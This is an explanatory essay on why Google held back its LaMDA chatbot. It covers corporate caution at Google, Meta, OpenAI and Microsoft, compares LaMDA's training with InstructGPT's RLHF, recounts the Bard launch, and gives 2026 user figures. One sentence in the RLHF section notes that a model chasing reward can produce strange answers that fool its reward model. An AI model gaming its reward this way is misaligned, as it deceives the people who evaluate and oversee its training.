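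Google's treatment of Imagen, a model that creates pictures from written descriptions, gives the story some indirect support. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explains that the company withheld Imagen from the public because the model had absorbed social stereotypes, including a bias towards people with lighter skin. At first Google blocked its image models from generating people at all, even in internal tests, and some of its own testers complained that other companies' models allowed it. Dean said Google held back chatbots because people expect a search engine to be accurate, but that doesn't apply to a program that makes pictures, so something else was making Google cautious about Imagen. The Gebru affair had left Google especially exposed to criticism over bias, and the company had also been turning down business over bias since 2019.

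The later episodes may have added to the delay, but nobody has shown by how much. Google became more open during the controversies, going from refusing any demo in January 2020 to a prerecorded demonstration, and then to an app that a limited number of people could use by August 2022. It might have moved faster without the controversies, but the larger change came after ChatGPT. Bloomberg's reporters, quoted in The Week's *AI*, wrote that Google's leadership "changed its appetite for risk" in December 2022.

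### Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft

Other companies were also cautious, though they had not forced out the leaders of an AI ethics team. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later called it boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject if a user brought up religion. It still made racist comments, but Meta defended it and left it up. In November Meta released Galactica, which summarised scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because critics had found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased.

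A person familiar with Meta's internal discussions told the Post that employees had to answer questions about how the public might misinterpret their work before they launched a product or published research. Public relations staff reviewed some projects. This is very close to what employees described at Google, so a large company could develop these habits without a dispute like Gebru's or Lemoine's. Meta is an imperfect comparison, though, because it had its own scandals and its compliance staff were still checking products against a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission about users' data. Meta was also somewhat bolder than Google, releasing BlenderBot to the public while Google was still taking sign-ups for a few narrow demos. Either the controversies at Google or its search business could explain that difference.

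OpenAI had been cautious too. In 2019 it gave researchers a version of its language model GPT-2 but initially held off releasing it to the public, saying that people could use it to produce huge amounts of deceptive, biased or abusive text. Worry about misuse was enough to make OpenAI cautious, even though it had no search engine to protect or ethics scandal to recover from.

OpenAI handled the worry by giving outsiders limited access to its model, whereas Google refused when Meena's team asked to do something similar. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that releasing its models had given OpenAI a real advantage, because it had spent two years using people's feedback to improve them. So Google was already more restrictive than OpenAI before Gebru left, and part of the gap between them in 2022 probably dates from then.

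Microsoft's record shows that a past scandal is a poor predictor of a company's later caution. Tay was a worse chatbot failure than any Google had suffered, and Microsoft was careful for some years afterwards. According to Reuters, one of its ethics panels debated voice-imitation software for more than two years before approving a restricted release in February 2021. Yet in February 2023 Microsoft announced a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, while Google was still testing Bard. By then seven years had passed since Tay, ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate mistakes, and Microsoft had far less search business to lose than Google.

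Three companies are too few to measure how much the controversies mattered, especially as they differed from Google in size, main business and past scandals. They do show that a company could hold back a language model for fear of harm or embarrassment without going through anything like Google's three episodes. They can't show that those episodes had no effect at Google, because that would require a comparison with a company that had Google's search business but none of its controversies. The closest comparison is with Google itself before December 2020. It had refused to release Meena, but Meena was weaker than LaMDA, and Google had less reason to take a risk on it.

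## Whether LaMDA was ready and whether the delay let OpenAI win

LaMDA was a much stronger chatbot than Meena, but it was probably less ready for the public than ChatGPT because Google had not trained it the same way. Google released a competing chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Four years later, OpenAI still has more chatbot users than Google but no longer has a clear lead in technology.

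### How Google trained LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explained in *LaMDA* how Google turned a model that had only learned to predict text into one that could hold a conversation. They wanted to improve the quality and safety of its replies, and their "groundedness", meaning whether a trustworthy source supports the model's claims about the world.

To assess quality, paid crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit almost any conversation. To assess safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, and in some they tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking rules Google had derived from its AI Principles.

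Google then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. When a user wrote something, the model drafted several replies and estimated how people would rate each one. The software discarded any draft below a safety threshold and ranked the rest, giving sensibleness three times the weight of the other two qualities. It showed the user only the top-ranked reply. Google also used the predicted ratings to pick 800,000 good turns of dialogue from its original data, and trained the model further on those.

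To teach LaMDA to base its claims on sources, crowdworkers checked them with a search tool and corrected its replies, and LaMDA learned to imitate them. In one example, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was nearly over before she had her first solo exhibitions. After two searches found no support for this, LaMDA's final reply mentioned Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement instead.

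Thoppilan and colleagues reported these scores for the largest model:

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible replies | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific replies | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting replies | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe replies | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Replies with factual claims that a known source supports | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The tuning worked, but the final scores would still have worried a search company. More than a quarter of the replies that made claims about the world weren't backed by a known source. Almost one reply in twenty broke a safety rule, though ordinary users would probably have seen fewer bad replies, because the test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that this was "not the final version of LaMDA" but a recipe from which Google could eventually make versions fit for release.

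### How OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions

Two months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to do what the user asked. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

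The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate "reward model", which gives any answer a score.
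3. The main model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and OpenAI's software adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

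If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If $y_w$ scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred get high probabilities.

A model that chases a high score can end up writing strange answers that fool the reward model. The third step therefore includes a penalty, and in its simplest form the software maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

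where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_1(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave after the first step, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The further the model moves from what it learned by imitation, the more score it has to gain to make up for it.

The method made a large difference. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

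RLHF helped less with the problems that had caused Google so much trouble. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues cited Gebru's "stochastic parrots" paper in their discussion of such harms. OpenAI released its models anyway and trained ChatGPT with the same basic method.

### Whether LaMDA matched ChatGPT

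Google used human ratings mainly to choose among replies that LaMDA had already drafted, while OpenAI used them to change what its model wrote. Google's raters also judged whether LaMDA was good to talk to, whereas OpenAI's contractors judged whether the model had done what someone asked. Only 8.4% of the prompts used to train OpenAI's reward model were chat, while 45.6% asked for a piece of writing. This fits Dean's later admission that Google hadn't appreciated how useful chatbots could be for tasks other than search.

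LaMDA could do some of these tasks. In the sample conversations that Thoppilan and colleagues published, it wrote short programs, gave a recipe for key lime pie and told a story in French. But when a user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624, it answered six.

On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, Pichai gave his most detailed account of LaMDA's condition. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT, but said Google had no end-to-end version trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time", which was why it had restricted what people could do with LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen. He added that years of measuring search quality had perhaps given Google a higher bar for releases.

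Pichai's account of RLHF agrees with the 2022 paper, which describes a method other than RLHF. His remark about toxicity is harder to check, because he didn't say which version he had tried, and the tuned model in the paper was fairly safe. He also has an interest in this explanation, since holding back an unfinished product makes a chief executive look better than being too timid to release a good one.

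LaMDA was not trained with RLHF, although Google's parent company had the expertise to do it. Researchers at its DeepMind lab had helped develop the technique in 2017, and in September 2022 the lab described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF but did not release to the public. If executives had been keener to launch a chatbot, they would probably have had one ready sooner.

Suleyman wasn't the only person at Google who wanted to release LaMDA, and Big Technology's view that it was equal to ChatGPT, and perhaps better, may be right about conversation. That view is less convincing about following instructions, which is much of what people came to use ChatGPT for. No published test compared the two directly, and the scores in the two companies' papers measure different things. LaMDA was probably close to ChatGPT as a language model but some months of work behind it as a product.

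### What happened when Google launched

Bard is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA. In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", and Pichai moved several teams onto AI, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Google gave a team 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor and shortened its reviews of new AI products.

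Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, the chatbot claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had done so years earlier. On 8 February, as news of the mistake spread, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value.

The Bloomberg investigation into Google's ethics staff found that one employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar", and others said its advice on landing a plane or scuba diving could get people killed. The head of Google's AI governance team overruled a risk evaluation in which her staff had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. She said that senior leaders had made the decision together and had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate.

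Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Many reviewers thought it was worse than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had upgraded a week earlier with a stronger model, GPT-4.

The executives' fear of factual errors was reasonable. Dean had warned about this in December, and one wrong sentence in an advertisement did Google more visible harm than ChatGPT's many mistakes had done to OpenAI. But the fear was exaggerated, because the harm didn't last. Alphabet's share price recovered within a few months, and people kept using chatbots that they knew to be unreliable.

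The error had nothing to do with bias or sentience, the subjects of the ethics controversies. Google did face a scandal of that kind in February 2024, when it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after the chatbot depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. The episode embarrassed Google, but Gemini has since gained hundreds of millions of users.

Bard is an imperfect test of whether LaMDA was ready. Google built it in a hurry and launched it on a smaller version of LaMDA that was cheaper to run, so a carefully prepared chatbot might have done better. Users could also compare it with ChatGPT. If Google had released the same product a year earlier, people might have been astonished, or they might have shown as little interest as they did in Meta's BlenderBot.

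### Obstacles that had nothing to do with ethics

Computing power was one constraint. Google trained the largest LaMDA model on 1,024 of its own AI chips for nearly 58 days, and then needed more chips to answer users. Each answer took a lot of computing because the model generated several replies and could call its search tool up to four times before responding. Brin has admitted that Google underinvested in computing for language models.

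Google also split its effort between two research labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which built separate language models. Brain had LaMDA, while DeepMind had Sparrow and the experience with RLHF. Google didn't merge the labs until April 2023, after Bard launched.

Many people at Google could also veto a launch. Some were reviewers applying the AI Principles, so this obstacle was partly about ethics, but lawyers, publicists and the managers of existing products had their own reasons to object. With so many possible vetoes, Google would have been slow to launch a risky product even without the controversies over Gebru and Lemoine. But Pichai could push a launch through when he thought it urgent, as the code red shows.

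Google may also have missed a sign of how quickly language models were improving. On Cheeky Pint, Pichai said OpenAI had been lucky to see its models used for programming through its work with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code. He thought the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 was perhaps more obvious in code than in ordinary language.

Regulators caused a further delay in Europe. In June 2023 their privacy concerns forced Google to postpone Bard's launch there, as Fortune (2023) reported.

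### How long the delay was

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pichai gave a much longer figure on Cheeky Pint, where he said that somewhere "in the multiverse" Google had probably shipped its chatbot "nine months later or something like that". He seems to have been guessing when Google would have launched if ChatGPT hadn't forced it to hurry. In October 2025 he had said "a few months". If nine months is right, Google would have launched around the end of August 2023, so ChatGPT brought the launch forward by more than five months.

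But 111 days is only the time Google took to respond. The argument that caution lost Google the market depends on how much earlier it could have launched. Google announced AI Test Kitchen 203 days before ChatGPT came out, and if it had released LaMDA to everyone then, it would have had a lead of more than six months. It is doubtful that Google could have kept that lead with a chatbot that hadn't been trained with RLHF.

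Even 111 days was a long time in this market. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and people came to use its name for this kind of product. Google would have had to foresee a success that seems to have surprised OpenAI itself. Elad Gil, who interviewed Pichai alongside the podcast's host, recalled from conversations with people who had worked on ChatGPT that it was "a little bit of a buried launch".

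### Who is ahead in late 2026

OpenAI leads in users. Adam Fry, who runs its consumer products, said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In August, Google announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). These figures aren't equivalent, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts towards Google's total but usually wouldn't count towards a weekly one.

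*Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users on 3 June 2026, about ten weeks before Google announced the same milestone for Gemini. In October, ChatGPT received 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites and Gemini received 24.2%, according to the web analytics company Similarweb. Gemini's share had been 13.6% a year earlier and had reached about 27.8% in May before falling.

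Similarweb doesn't count mobile apps, so it misses much of Gemini's use on Android phones. Google's total for the Gemini app also leaves out AI Mode, the chatbot built into its search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users. OpenAI has won more users for its chatbot, but Google still dominates search, its main business. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate that people ask ChatGPT only about a fifth as many search-like questions as they ask Google.

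The lead in technology has been much less stable. On 1 December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman (2025) attributed it to Google's comeback with Gemini 3 and to growing competition from Anthropic and Meta. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman told staff in a memo quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and easier to personalise, and that he delayed work on AI agents and advertising to achieve this. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

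Pichai acknowledged on Cheeky Pint that Google had fallen behind on the most advanced language models. He thought outsiders probably first saw that Google had caught up when it released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, two years after Bard. A 111-day launch delay can't by itself explain a two-year technical gap. Underinvestment and the divided labs are better explanations, though an earlier launch would have given Google more user feedback and more reason to spend money.

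The delay better explains OpenAI's lead in users, which has outlasted its lead in technology. Many people formed a habit of using ChatGPT before Google offered a chatbot, and Gemini's share of web visits fell in the second half of 2026 even though its models were competitive. But ChatGPT was also the better product for much of its first two years, so launching first can't explain the whole lead. Starting late also didn't prevent other companies from gaining users. Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to the general public in July 2023, nearly four months after Bard, and Claude's share of web visits grew from 2.3% in October 2025 to 11.5% in October 2026.
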